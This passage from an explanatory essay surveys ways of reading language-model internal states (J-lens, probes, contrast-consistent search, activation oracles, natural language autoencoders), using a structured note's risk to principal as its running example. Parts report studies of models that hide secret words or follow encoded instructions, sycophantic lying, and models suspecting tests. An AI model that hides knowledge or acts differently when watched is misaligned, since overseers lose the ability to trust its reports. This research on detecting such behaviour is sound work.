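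The lists also cover a fairly small part of each state. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are active at a typical position, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the state beyond what random directions would explain. At some positions the top words make no sense to a human reader. The researchers haven't measured how often this happens.

### A list for the note

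Suppose someone applies the J-lens to the last position of the prompt about the note. At the middle layers, the lens lists "loss", "principal", "half" and "risk", while the model's top-ranked next token is "receive". These words are invented, because nobody seems to have published such a reading, but they are about as favorable as a reading could be.

The words would show that the state disposes the model to talk about loss and principal, which can't be seen from the top-ranked token. But the same words would fit a note that protects principal. If "not" were also on the list, it could negate the loss, the fall in the index or something else. The list also doesn't show whether the loss is the investor's or the index's or, if the prompt compared two notes, which one can lose money. *Verbalizable Representations* acknowledges this limit of the J-lens.

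The scores don't measure how likely an event is either. After the softmax they look like probabilities, and "loss" might get 0.3. That number would reflect how highly the word "loss" scores relative to other words, not the model's estimate of the chance that the investor loses money. "Loss" could score lower in a state about a note that will almost certainly lose principal than in one about a safe bond whose brochure discusses loss at length.

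Sometimes the listed words may reflect only the topic of the text. Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 long lists of words and applied the J-lens at each comma. After the single word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", which the model hadn't read. After eight animals, it mostly showed animals, whether or not they had appeared in the list. A prompt with "note", "index" and "investor" might likewise bring up "principal" because it is related to the topic. Mentioning a concept can also make it appear. Telling the model to ignore a concept made it appear more often than giving no instruction, and a bare mention could work almost as well as telling the model to think about it. So if a user writes "I'm not worried about losing my principal", "losing" and "principal" may appear in the lists simply because the user wrote them.

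The J-lens scores single tokens, so a reader has to piece together a phrase such as "loss of principal", which takes at least three. Anthropic has tried extending the method to phrases. The claim's score may also be split among "loss", "lose", "losing" and "shortfall", so that none of them ranks high. And "principal" can also mean the head of a school, the person an agent acts for, or "main". All its senses share one row of the unembedding matrix, so the score can't show which one the state supports.

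A method from He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, can partly separate the senses. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few reusable parts, on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The row $w_v$ for token $v$ becomes

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are directions that many tokens share (the *features*), $z_{v,i}$ is how much of feature $i$ the token uses, and $r_v$ is what the features fail to capture. Whatever vector $\tilde h$ a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, feature $i$ contributes $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h \cdot d_i)$ to the token's score. On a small Qwen model, the score for "bug" drew more on features about insects in one context and more on features about software in another. With eight features per sense, the method identified the sense of 20 ambiguous words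 with about 90% accuracy, compared with 41% when they shuffled the training labels.

For the note, this could show whether the score for "principal" comes from features about money or about schools, but not whether the principal is safe, because the word has the same sense either way.

Comparing two lists is more informative than studying one. If "loss" ranks far higher for this note than for an otherwise identical note whose terms protect the principal, the difference can't come from the topic alone. It could still come from the changed words in the prompt, and finding out would require testing several phrasings of the protection.

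### When lenses disagree

The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent replication on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). The replication compared how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested on the small model and at 22 of 23 on the medium one. At the remaining layer, its median rank was 220, compared with 221 for the logit lens. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. The code passed the obvious checks, including that it gave exactly the logit lens when $J_l$ was the identity.

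Much of that result follows from scoring the lenses on the next token. A lens that lists "loss" at a middle layer is marked wrong if the next token is "receive", so a tuned lens would be expected to do best, even though it is the least suitable for finding unspoken content. But the replication also scored the lenses on the five tokens after the next one, which is closer to what the J-lens is for, and the J-lens scored lower there too. On GPT-2 medium, the gap was larger for more distant tokens. This is evidence against using the J-lens on small models of that kind. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, and such small models may do little unspoken reasoning for any lens to find.

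Results on larger models are better, though they don't all favor the J-lens over the logit lens. Another group reproduced several of Anthropic's findings on Qwen 3.6 27B after fitting the J-lens on just 25 prompts. Brauer and colleagues used a J-lens fitted to DeepSeek V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, to find numbers the model was adding silently. It found them at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracies within two percentage points. The logit lens, which needs no fitting, may therefore be good enough for simple content in the later half of a large model. *R-lens*, a post on a variant meant to be more faithful in early layers, uses a more suitable test than next-token accuracy. It checks whether a known unspoken word, such as "dog" when a couplet's first line ends in "fog", appears among the lens's top ten words. The variant's advantage over the J-lens grew with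 model size and was absent in the smallest models, another sign that results from very small models don't carry over to larger ones.

The replication also shows that a lens can score well without revealing anything about the internal state. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in $J_l$ made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But over 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ever came first in its lists, all of them common filler such as commas. Common tokens are often a reasonable guess, so a lens can do well on a ranking test even if its output doesn't depend on the state.

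Another problem is that a lens's output depends on the language of the text used to fit it. He et al. fitted J-lenses on English and on Chinese text and applied them to the same internal states. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" and the Chinese-fitted lens gave the Chinese word for it. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses ranked different tokens first for 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on separate samples of the same language disagreed for only 1% to 10%, so sampling variation explains little of the disagreement between languages. English and German lenses also disagreed, even though the researchers left out words that look alike in the two languages.

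Anthropic's researchers found English words in the middle layers while Sonnet 4.5 answered a question in Chinese, and took this as a sign that the model reasons partly in English. Some of the English could come from the text they used to fit the lens. On Qwen3.5-9B, He and colleagues found that for 39 of 80 prompts, a lens fitted on English text mostly produced Latin script, while one fitted on Chinese text mostly produced Chinese.

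For a claim about risk, it matters less whether the lens produces "loss" in English or Chinese if the underlying concept is the same, and often it is, though not always. When the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first, the same feature contributed most to both top scores 44% of the time on Qwen and about 60% of the time on Ministral.

The researchers haven't tested whether the subject of the fitting text matters as well as its language, but it plausibly does. In a collection of prospectuses, almost any state about a security may make "principal" more likely somewhere later in the text, so a J-lens fitted on it could list the word for every bond. To address a different concern, He and colleagues propose varying how often the fitting text mentions oversight and checking whether the lens then finds more signs that a model suspects a test. Researchers could do the same with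 investment risk. Until someone does, an auditor who finds "principal" with one lens should fit a second on different text and check that it also lists the word.

If the two lenses disagree, there is no independent record of the state's meaning to show which is right. Changing the method matters as much as changing the text. He et al. found that a J-lens and a lens related to the tuned lens, both fitted on the same English text, ranked different tokens first for 49% to 92% of prompts on Qwen. One recent proposal would define a state's meaning as the token it leads to when its position can't attend to any other. This definition gives one answer per state and needs no fitting text, but that answer may not be the one an auditor needs. It leaves out later positions, where a claim about the note may have its effect.

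In the toy model, "lose", "receive" and "only" were all correct readings because each lens measured something different. This suggests that a reading can be useful without being the meaning of the state, as long as the report names the lens, the layer and the text used to fit the lens. For some prompts, a reading can also be partly checked. The model can't normally count a spider's legs without identifying the spider, so a lens that misses "spider" has missed something the model represents. Anthropic's researchers also replaced "spider" with "ant" in the state, which changed the answer from 8 to 6. No such check exists for the note, since the model can write "receive" without having determined whether the principal is at risk.

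### Who turns the list into a claim

Someone still has to interpret the list, and may add more information than the lens provided. Brauer and colleagues provide the best measurements of this. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open models, questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and placed meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. On sums with one looked-up fact, the filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 54% to about 72%, so the models were using the extra positions to compute something that the text didn't show.

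To find out what the model represented at the filler positions, the researchers applied the logit lens at each of them in the second half of the layers. They subtracted each token's average probability over all the questions, to remove words that appear regardless of content, then added up what was left and listed the 50 top tokens for each question. Another language model, acting as a judge, received the list without the original question and had to name what the first model was representing. The better of the two judges tested put the hidden values among its top two guesses in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. When the researchers swapped the lists between questions, accuracy dropped to about 1%, so the judge wasn't just guessing values typical of such questions.

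Telling the judges what to look for improved their answers. They named the right city up to 11 or 13 percentage points more often when the prompt asked which city the model was thinking about, rather than which person, place or thing. But every question in that test involved a city, so the gain doesn't show how often this prompt would lead a judge to name a city when the model wasn't thinking about one. Asking "What risk was the model thinking about?" has the same weakness, because it presupposes that there was a risk.

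Two other controls show where the judge gets its answers. On DeepSeek's sums of two atomic numbers, the better judge found both numbers in 82% of cases from the full list, but in only 36% when the researchers deleted everything except numbers, so it was relying heavily on the surrounding words. When they instead kept the words and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still found both in 39%. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge mostly selects among candidates in the list, and the drop from 82% to 39% supports this. In that 39%, though, the judge must have found the numbers another way, most likely from the names of elements. One of their lists has the Chinese word for boron at the top, and a judge that knows boron's atomic number can infer 5 without seeing the digit. On a task with made-up variable names, which provided no such context, the judge added almost nothing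 to the raw list.

With the note, a judge could likewise infer the claim from the other financial words on the list, even if neither "loss" nor "principal" appears there. Swapping in lists from unrelated prompts wouldn't reveal this, because those lists would lack the financial words too. A better control would give the judge only the words of the prompt, with no reading from the model, and count how often the judge still infers the claim.

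## Reading an internal state as a yes-or-no answer

Someone has to interpret a list of words to get a claim from it. A *probe*, a small classifier trained on internal states, instead answers one fixed yes-or-no question, such as "can this product lose principal?" The person who builds the probe chooses the question and supplies the training examples, so the claim can still come from those examples rather than from the model.

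### How a linear probe works

Building a probe starts with a collection of texts that someone has labelled "yes" or "no". The researcher runs the model on each text, saves the state $h$ at one layer and one position, and leaves the model's own weights alone. A linear probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$s = w \cdot h + b.$$

If $s$ is above a threshold, usually 0, the answer is yes. Logistic regression, a common way to find $w$ and $b$, turns $s$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the correct labels get high probabilities. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, $w$ has 8,192 weights and $b$ is a single constant.

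Unlike a lens, a probe doesn't need any single word in the vocabulary to stand for the claim, so it could read the toy model's *exposure* coordinate directly.

With 8,192 weights and a constant, a probe can separate almost any 8,193 states, whatever their labels, for some choice of $w$ and $b$. A probe trained on 1,000 texts can therefore get every training label right even if the labels are random, so the meaningful test is its performance on texts held out of training.

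Researchers usually report this performance as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe with a high AUC can still label every example "yes" if the threshold is too low.

### Pairs that differ only in the claim

A probe for the note needs a narrower claim, because any issuer could default and every note would therefore be labeled "yes". A usable claim is "a fall in the index can reduce the principal repaid at maturity, even if the issuer pays everything it owes". With this claim, capital-protected notes are labeled "no" and unprotected notes are labeled "yes".

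Suppose the "yes" examples describe unprotected notes, the "no" examples are soup recipes, and the state has two numbers, *topic* (how financial the text is) and *exposure*. The simplest linear probe sets $w$ to the average "yes" state minus the average "no" state and puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. If unprotected notes have the state (4, 2) and recipes have (0, 0), then $w$ is (4, 2) and $b$ is −10. If the "no" examples instead describe protected notes, with the state (4, 0), then $w$ is (0, 2) and $b$ is −2.

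| Text | State | Score, trained against recipes | Score, trained against protected notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected note | (4, 2) | 10 | 2 |
| Protected note | (4, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| Soup recipe | (0, 0) | −10 | −2 |

The probe trained on unprotected notes and recipes wrongly classifies the protected note as one that can lose principal, because most of its score comes from the financial wording. A held-out test wouldn't reveal this error if it also used only unprotected notes and recipes, because the probe would classify all of them correctly.

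Even two descriptions of notes can differ in telltale words, such as "guaranteed". A stricter pair uses exactly the same words:

- "The interest depends on the index and the principal does not." (protected)
- "The principal depends on the index and the interest does not." (unprotected)

These sentences can be told apart by which noun comes first, though not by counting words. Adding "The principal does not depend on the index and the interest does" (protected) and "The interest does not depend on the index and the principal does" (unprotected) removes that cue. But the phrase "principal does not" still appears in every description of a protected note and in none of the others, so the test set should also include wordings that the training set lacks, such as "An investor who put in $1,000 gets $500 back if the index halves."

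Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used this kind of design for logic. They gave the very small model Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion that either followed from them or differed from the true conclusion by one change of meaning. They trained the probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The AUC was 0.96, and it was still 0.82 when they removed the premises, even though there was then nothing for a conclusion to follow from. Negation was the main clue, because negated sentences tend to sound less plausible by themselves. When the false conclusion swapped two roles but kept the same words, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them. The equivalent check for the note is to delete its terms, or replace them with another note's,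 and see whether the probe's output changes.

Sometimes neither label fits. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that truth probes need a third class for statements that a model lacks the information to call true or false. They found a separate signal for such statements in the 16 models they studied. In the table, the probe trained on matched notes gives the recipe the same score as the protected note. The running prompt about the 9% note leaves out the terms, so the right answer to the narrower question is also "neither", but a two-way probe will still output yes or no.

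Several other confounds need their own test cases. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) lists answer length and cues in the question among the confounds reported in earlier work, and balances its labels so that the answer alone doesn't predict the label. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted while the model complies with its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer those instructions prescribe. Some test cases must therefore make the two differ, for example by telling the model to describe an unprotected note as safe. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicts one model's errors from another model's states. If this works as well as using the first model's own states, the probe has learned about the questions, such as which are hard, and nothing specific to the first model.

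A probe's training examples also determine where it works. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and attributes their differences mainly to their training data. One probe, trained on bare statements about cities and translations, can struggle with text in a chat layout. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the types together, including sycophantic lying, gave good results on every type, so the failure came from the choice of training examples.

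### Answers that models encode and do not give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, made an early case that probes can find correct answers behind wrong outputs. They had four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, labelled each answer right or wrong, and trained probes to predict the label. The probes worked best on the state at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", rather than at the end of the reply. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the probe's AUC was 0.71 at the last token and 0.85 at the answer. The best score computed from the model's outputs in the main comparison had an AUC of 0.75. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probe's lead over the best output-based score was smaller, 0.83 against 0.79.

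Orgad and colleagues also found questions where the probe picked out the correct answer although the model kept generating a wrong one. Probes trained on one task worked on another only if the two needed similar skills; otherwise, they did no better than the model's own token scores. The researchers concluded from this that the models encode several different notions of truth.

Detecting that an answer is wrong doesn't require knowing the right one, since the model might only be unsure. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge through comparisons between answers to the same question. Take every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible incorrect answer $\tilde a$ to a question $q$, and let $\Omega$ be the set of these pairs. For a scoring method $S$,

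$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big],$$

the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external scoring method may use only the model's token probabilities, while an internal one may use its states. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method gives a higher average $K$ than every external method, by a statistically reliable margin.

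One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
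| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer scores higher in three pairs when answers are scored by their probability of being generated, in five when the model is asked to verify them, and in all eight when the probe scores them. But all of the probe's scores are below 0.5, so a yes-or-no classifier using the probe with the usual threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer, including the two correct ones.

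Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it wasn't among them. The probe had a higher $K$ than the best of three external methods in every setting, by 40% on average, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. The best external method was always asking the model to verify an answer. An auditor who asks "Is it true that this note can lose principal?" may therefore recover much of what a free reply leaves out.

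For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. One such answer was "Volvo Buses". Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the correct answer to the sampled ones when it was missing raised accuracy to 32.0%.

This is good evidence that a model can recognize an answer it almost never gives, but weaker evidence that the answer was already in the state behind the next token. The researchers put each candidate answer into the text before they read the state, so the probe measured how the model processed "Volvo Buses" after reading it. Orgad and colleagues likewise got their best readings from the answer the model had just written. At the end of the question, before any reply, their trivia AUCs were 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for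 Llama, and those probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, not what the right answer was. For the note, probing the state after the text "it can lose principal" is therefore a different test from probing the state behind "receive".

### How much the output already shows

In Villuri and colleagues' logic test, Qwen3-0.6B's top-ranked answer was "YES" all 1,200 times, whether or not the conclusion followed, while the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly. But the model's logits contained most of the same information. The margin between them, the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit, had an AUC of 0.89 without any training. It tended to be larger for valid conclusions, but it was always positive, on average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Changing only the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly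 the same effect, because it shifted the margins back to around zero and left their ranking largely unchanged.

On the larger Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than the margin's. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, and the evidence supports this for yes-or-no questions on models of this size. For the note, the first check should be the logits for "Yes" and "No" on matched protected and unprotected notes. If "No" always has the higher logit, but by much less for the unprotected notes, the output logits already distinguish the two kinds of note.

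That doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. Its $K$ compares answers to the same question, so shifting all their scores equally doesn't change it, and a misplaced threshold can't produce the gap. The tasks also differ, since *Inside-Out* tests recall of obscure facts, while Villuri and colleagues' models checked short proofs. Another result from Villuri and colleagues is a bigger problem for studies of free-written answers. When their models had to write the conclusions themselves, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did (an AUC of 0.95 against 0.82 at 4 billion parameters). These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without a probe. Orgad and colleagues' models may not have failed that way, but a probe trained on free-written answers still needs to be compared with simple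 text features.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal comes from the model's confidence. The probes predicted the loss at each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. A probe can do this well by detecting low confidence, which the probability of the top-ranked token already shows. Carmichael therefore ranked the tokens by probe score and by loss, removed from both rankings whatever the top probability and the length of the state vector could predict, and correlated what was left. On GPT-2, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.29. Across 14 models, these controls removed 60.3% of the signal on average.

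A further control removed whatever a small network could predict about the loss from the final-layer state. On GPT-2, about half of the remaining signal was left, so the middle layers held information about likely errors that this network couldn't recover from the final layer. But in five of the models tested, almost nothing remained. The table lists these five alongside two related models that kept the signal.

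| Model | Left after removing confidence | Left after also removing the final-layer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Pythia 1.4B-deduped | 0.100 | −0.012 |

Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too close to what random probes can reach. The Pythia models share a training recipe, so their results are easier to interpret than Llama's. The three Pythia runs that lost the signal all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, and no other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads. Pythia 1.4B had a strong signal of 0.31 after 1,000 training steps but later lost it, while its predictions kept improving. A more flexible, nonlinear probe didn't recover it. Layer and head counts aren't the whole explanation, because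 Mistral 7B has the same counts as Llama 3.1 8B but kept a signal of 0.31.

These results concern surprise at the next token, not truth. Llama 3.1 8B could therefore lack this signal and still represent that a note is unprotected. But the results show that a probing result from one model may not hold for a closely related one, so an auditor has to repeat the controls on the model being audited. Where the signal exists, it can help catch errors. When allowed to flag 20% of answers, a probe trained on Wikipedia text, and not on question answering, caught about one in eight of the confident errors that monitoring the output's confidence had missed.

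### Recall, truth and the wording of the answer

True answers usually involve recall as well as confidence. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and that such recall accompanies a true answer only some of the time. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago can correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", but the same association can lead it to give "Chicago" incorrectly after "Barack Obama was born in the city of".

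To test this, they sorted the wrong answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B by how much each depended on the subject. They blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. An error counted as associated, like "Chicago", if the probabilities moved more than the average for correct answers. Otherwise it counted as unassociated, a guess with little connection to the subject. On Llama, probes separated correct answers from unassociated errors with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but from associated errors with AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer token separated associated errors from correct answers no better than chance, so the model was about as confident in both.

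The probes still beat chance on associated errors, so they don't detect recall alone. Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's mistakes, but they were concentrated on well-known subjects, which users are likely to ask about. This objection affects Orgad and colleagues' error detection more than *Inside-Out*, which compares several answers about the same subject. In the Volvo example, "BMW" is the kind of strongly associated error that should fool a recall detector, yet the probe ranked it near the bottom. That is a single case, and nobody seems to have checked how $K$ behaves on associated errors in general.

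If a user gives only the name of the note's product line, and the model associates that line with capital protection, the internal state may show strong recall whether or not this particular note is protected. If the prompt includes the note's terms, the model has to work out the answer from them, which Cheang and colleagues' short factual completions don't cover.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, found that a probe's score can depend on different information for different answers. They trained probes to detect wrong answers in 12 models, then blocked attention from the key words of the question. This flipped the probe's prediction for some answers, which they call question-anchored, but not for the rest, which they call answer-anchored.

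Sorting answers by whether the verdict flips always produces two groups, so other tests are more informative. When Luo and colleagues replaced the subject of the question with a different one, the verdict changed much more often for question-anchored answers. When they ran the model on its answer alone, the probe's output barely changed for answer-anchored ones. Question-anchored answers were more often correct and tended to concern popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones were more often about obscure subjects. The internal state also predicts which kind of answer the model has given, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.93 in the models they report. Using this prediction to adjust how much the answer draws on the question improved error detection for Llama-3-8B from 0.89 to 0.94 on one dataset and from 0.70 to 0.79 on another.

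An answer-anchored score would be misleading for the note. Suppose the model writes "The investor will receive the full principal back, whatever the index does", and a probe classifies the sentence as false. It may do so only because sweeping promises are often false, without using the note's terms. Blocking attention from the terms, or deleting them, would test this. If the score stays the same, it doesn't depend on the terms.

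### Searching for beliefs without labels

All of these probes learn from labels that people assign based on what is true, not on what the model holds to be true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label it false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training has no basis for calling it true or false. A probe trained on such labels may capture the labeller's knowledge instead of the model's.

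Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, tries to do without labels. It assumes that whatever represents the model's beliefs should be consistent, so a claim and its denial should get probabilities that add up to one. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, set out the method. Each statement appears twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). A linear probe gives each version a probability $p$, and training minimizes

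$$\big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2,$$

averaged over all the statements. The first term penalizes inconsistency. The second penalizes the easy way out, which is to answer 0.5 every time. After training, the probe's verdict on a statement is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$.

But many things besides beliefs are consistent in this sense. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that for any way of dividing statements into two groups, some probe reproduces that division with zero loss. For example, suppose half the statements about notes end in "banana" and half in "shed". A probe could give "banana" statements 1 with "Yes" and 0 with "No", and do the reverse for "shed" statements. Each pair then adds up to 1 and contains a 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The verdict is 1 for every "banana" statement and 0 for every "shed" statement, regardless of the notes'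 terms.

The proof doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can find this solution, so the researchers tested whether one would. When they added "banana" or "shed" to the statements given to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the search often found which word was present instead of whether the statement was true. When the text mentioned someone else's opinion, the search tended to find that opinion. Results also changed a lot with the prompt, and ordinary clustering, which doesn't check consistency, did about as well. The researchers conclude that the method finds whatever feature is most prominent. In a set of investment texts, that could be whether a brochure sounds optimistic or whether the user sounds worried.

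Farquhar and colleagues had also expected the method to pick up the beliefs of people the model was simulating, but their experiment on this gave inconsistent results with low accuracy. They still think this is a valid concern, because a capable model has to represent what other people believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as its own.

Sadiekh and colleagues added a control for part of the problem. They applied the search to 16 models using matched pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only by an added "not". They then replaced "not" with a meaningless string, "ttt". In models whose states separated the two kinds of statement well, the scores got worse, as they should if the probe was responding to the negation and not just to an extra word. The same test could be run by replacing "the principal is not protected" with "the principal is ttt protected".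 A probe that passes has detected the sentence's claim about protection, but it would also pass if the state represented only the brochure's position and not the model's own.

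## Reading an internal state as sentences

A lens produces words without the grammar to connect them, and a probe produces one number for one question. An *activation verbalizer*, a language model trained to describe another model's internal state in sentences, can write out a whole claim, such as "This note can lose principal", including who loses what and whether a "not" belongs in it. However, any good language model can write a sensible sentence about a structured note without reading an internal state.

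### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers questions about a state in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles by fine-tuning (further training) copies of the models they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each state and then a question, such as "Can the investor lose principal?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the state $v$ to the oracle's own state $h$ at the placeholder:

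$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

This rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so states from any layer have a size the oracle can handle. The oracle's later layers then process the sum as they would the state at any other position.

About a million training examples came from three tasks. In the first, the studied model followed a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of a conversation), such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and the oracle answered questions about it. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the third, the oracle received states from up to 20 neighboring tokens and wrote the text just before or after them. This third task needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples.

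Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep a secret. A *taboo model* gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. Across 20 taboo versions of Gemma-2-9B, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a Llama-3.3-70B model that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle's lead was smaller, 59% to 52%.

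In another test, they fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompts, and gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of states. An auditing agent could tell from the oracle's answers that the fine-tuning was about risky finance. But the agent identified only a topic, and that topic came from a change to the whole model, so the test provides little evidence about whether an oracle could read a claim about one note.

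Oracles also answer when they have little evidence, because their training never rewarded them for expressing uncertainty. The question can make this worse if it already contains the words the auditor hopes to find, as in "Can the investor lose principal?"

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic in May 2026. It pairs a verbalizer, which describes a state, with a *reconstructor*, which tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the information in it. One round of training works like this:

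1. The studied model reads some text. The software takes its state $h$ at one position, usually from a layer two-thirds of the way through, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description and has a slot for one token, which the software fills with $h$ times a constant. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy of the studied model cut off at the same layer, reads $z$. A learned linear map with an offset turns its last state into an estimate of $h$.
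4. Both models learn from the squared error. The reconstructor does so by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error.

Writing AV for the verbalizer and AR for the reconstructor, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right].$$

Researchers usually turn this error into a score called the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If $V$ is the error from guessing the average state $\bar h$ every time, then

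$$V = \mathbb{E}_h\,\|h - \bar h\|^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = \frac{V - \mathcal{L}}{V}.$$

If $V$ is 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer state in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first fine-tune both models on summaries. To write each summary, Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text and describes what a language model would need to represent at the end of it. Training on these summaries gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

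They trained NLAs for three Claude models and checked the descriptions in five settings where they could predict some of what the state contained. Scores improved during training in all five, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They note that a model that only read the input text would probably do well on all of these tests. They also checked whether the descriptions carried a hidden code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

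Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that for several taboo models, a verbalizer trained on layer 24 named the secret word more reliably when given states from an earlier layer than from layer 24 itself. Giving it states from 28 layers at once also improved recovery of those words.

For the note, a description might read: "Structured investment product with exposure to falling markets. A Swiss bank issues the note for three years at 9%. 'The investor will' needs an outcome, probably the loss of part of the principal." This invented example has the usual style. It contains the full claim, along with a Swiss bank and a three-year term that are not in the prompt.

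### Why good reconstruction doesn't make every sentence true

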